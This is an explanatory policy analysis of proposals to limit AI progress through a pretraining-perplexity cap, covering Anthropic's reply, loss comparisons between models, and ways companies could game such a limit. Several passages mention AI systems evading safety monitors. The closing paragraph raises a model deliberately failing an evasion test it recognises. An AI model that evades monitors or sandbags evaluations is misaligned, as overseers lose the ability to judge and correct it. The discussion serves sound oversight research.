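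Perplexity would be a very imprecise alarm for a particular danger. It doesn't distinguish between the things a model learns, so it can't show whether a model has learned to deceive or only to write better code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. Most models that cross a perplexity limit could well be harmless, and delaying them would delay their benefits.

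Whether this counts as low precision depends again on what "dangerous" describes. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, a very large lead over people is itself the danger. Useful and dangerous structure would then overlap completely, and a good measure of capability would be a precise alarm.

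### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published values with Anthropic's internal version of a capability score that combines many benchmarks. The table uses the figures Faisal reports.

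| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

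This matters for particular dangers as well as for general ability. For example, mentions of alignment tests became much more common in the outputs of OpenAI's o3 during capability training after pretraining, so the base model's perplexity could not have reflected the increase.

Kaplan also objects that limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. A limit could therefore increase the danger it was meant to control. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that progress in monitoring AI deserves at least as much attention as measures of performance, which also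 supports looking beyond perplexity.

The remaining drawback is that a company could worsen its loss without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be extremely capable.

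A company could get round a limit more subtly by training its model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless extra token at every step. Every correct token then gets 0.9 times its former probability, which raises the loss by $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. That is more than the difference between a loss of 0.8 and a loss of 0.7, and the company can undo it by ignoring the extra token when it uses the model. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

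Comparing loss between companies raises a simpler problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If the total loss on a word is 2, the average is 1 when the word has two tokens and 0.67 when it has three. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove most of the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

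Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what happens while a limit is in force. Companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them on their largest models. At the recent pace, six months of these unused methods would add up to an improvement of about 0.08 in log-perplexity. If someone stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

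Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, though they prefer other ways of slowing progress. They think the limit would gain time, auditors would probably notice the worst cheating, and companies could improve the standard later. They also note that Pachocki had already named several of these difficulties, including the neglect of reinforcement learning and the lack of a link to tests that developers can act on.

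Kaplan proposes replacing the single limit with three measurements: general capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Measuring capability after training would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but it still wouldn't separate dangerous ability from useful ability. Testing for evasion is closer to measuring a specific danger, so a high score should be more informative than low perplexity. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test could fail it on purpose.
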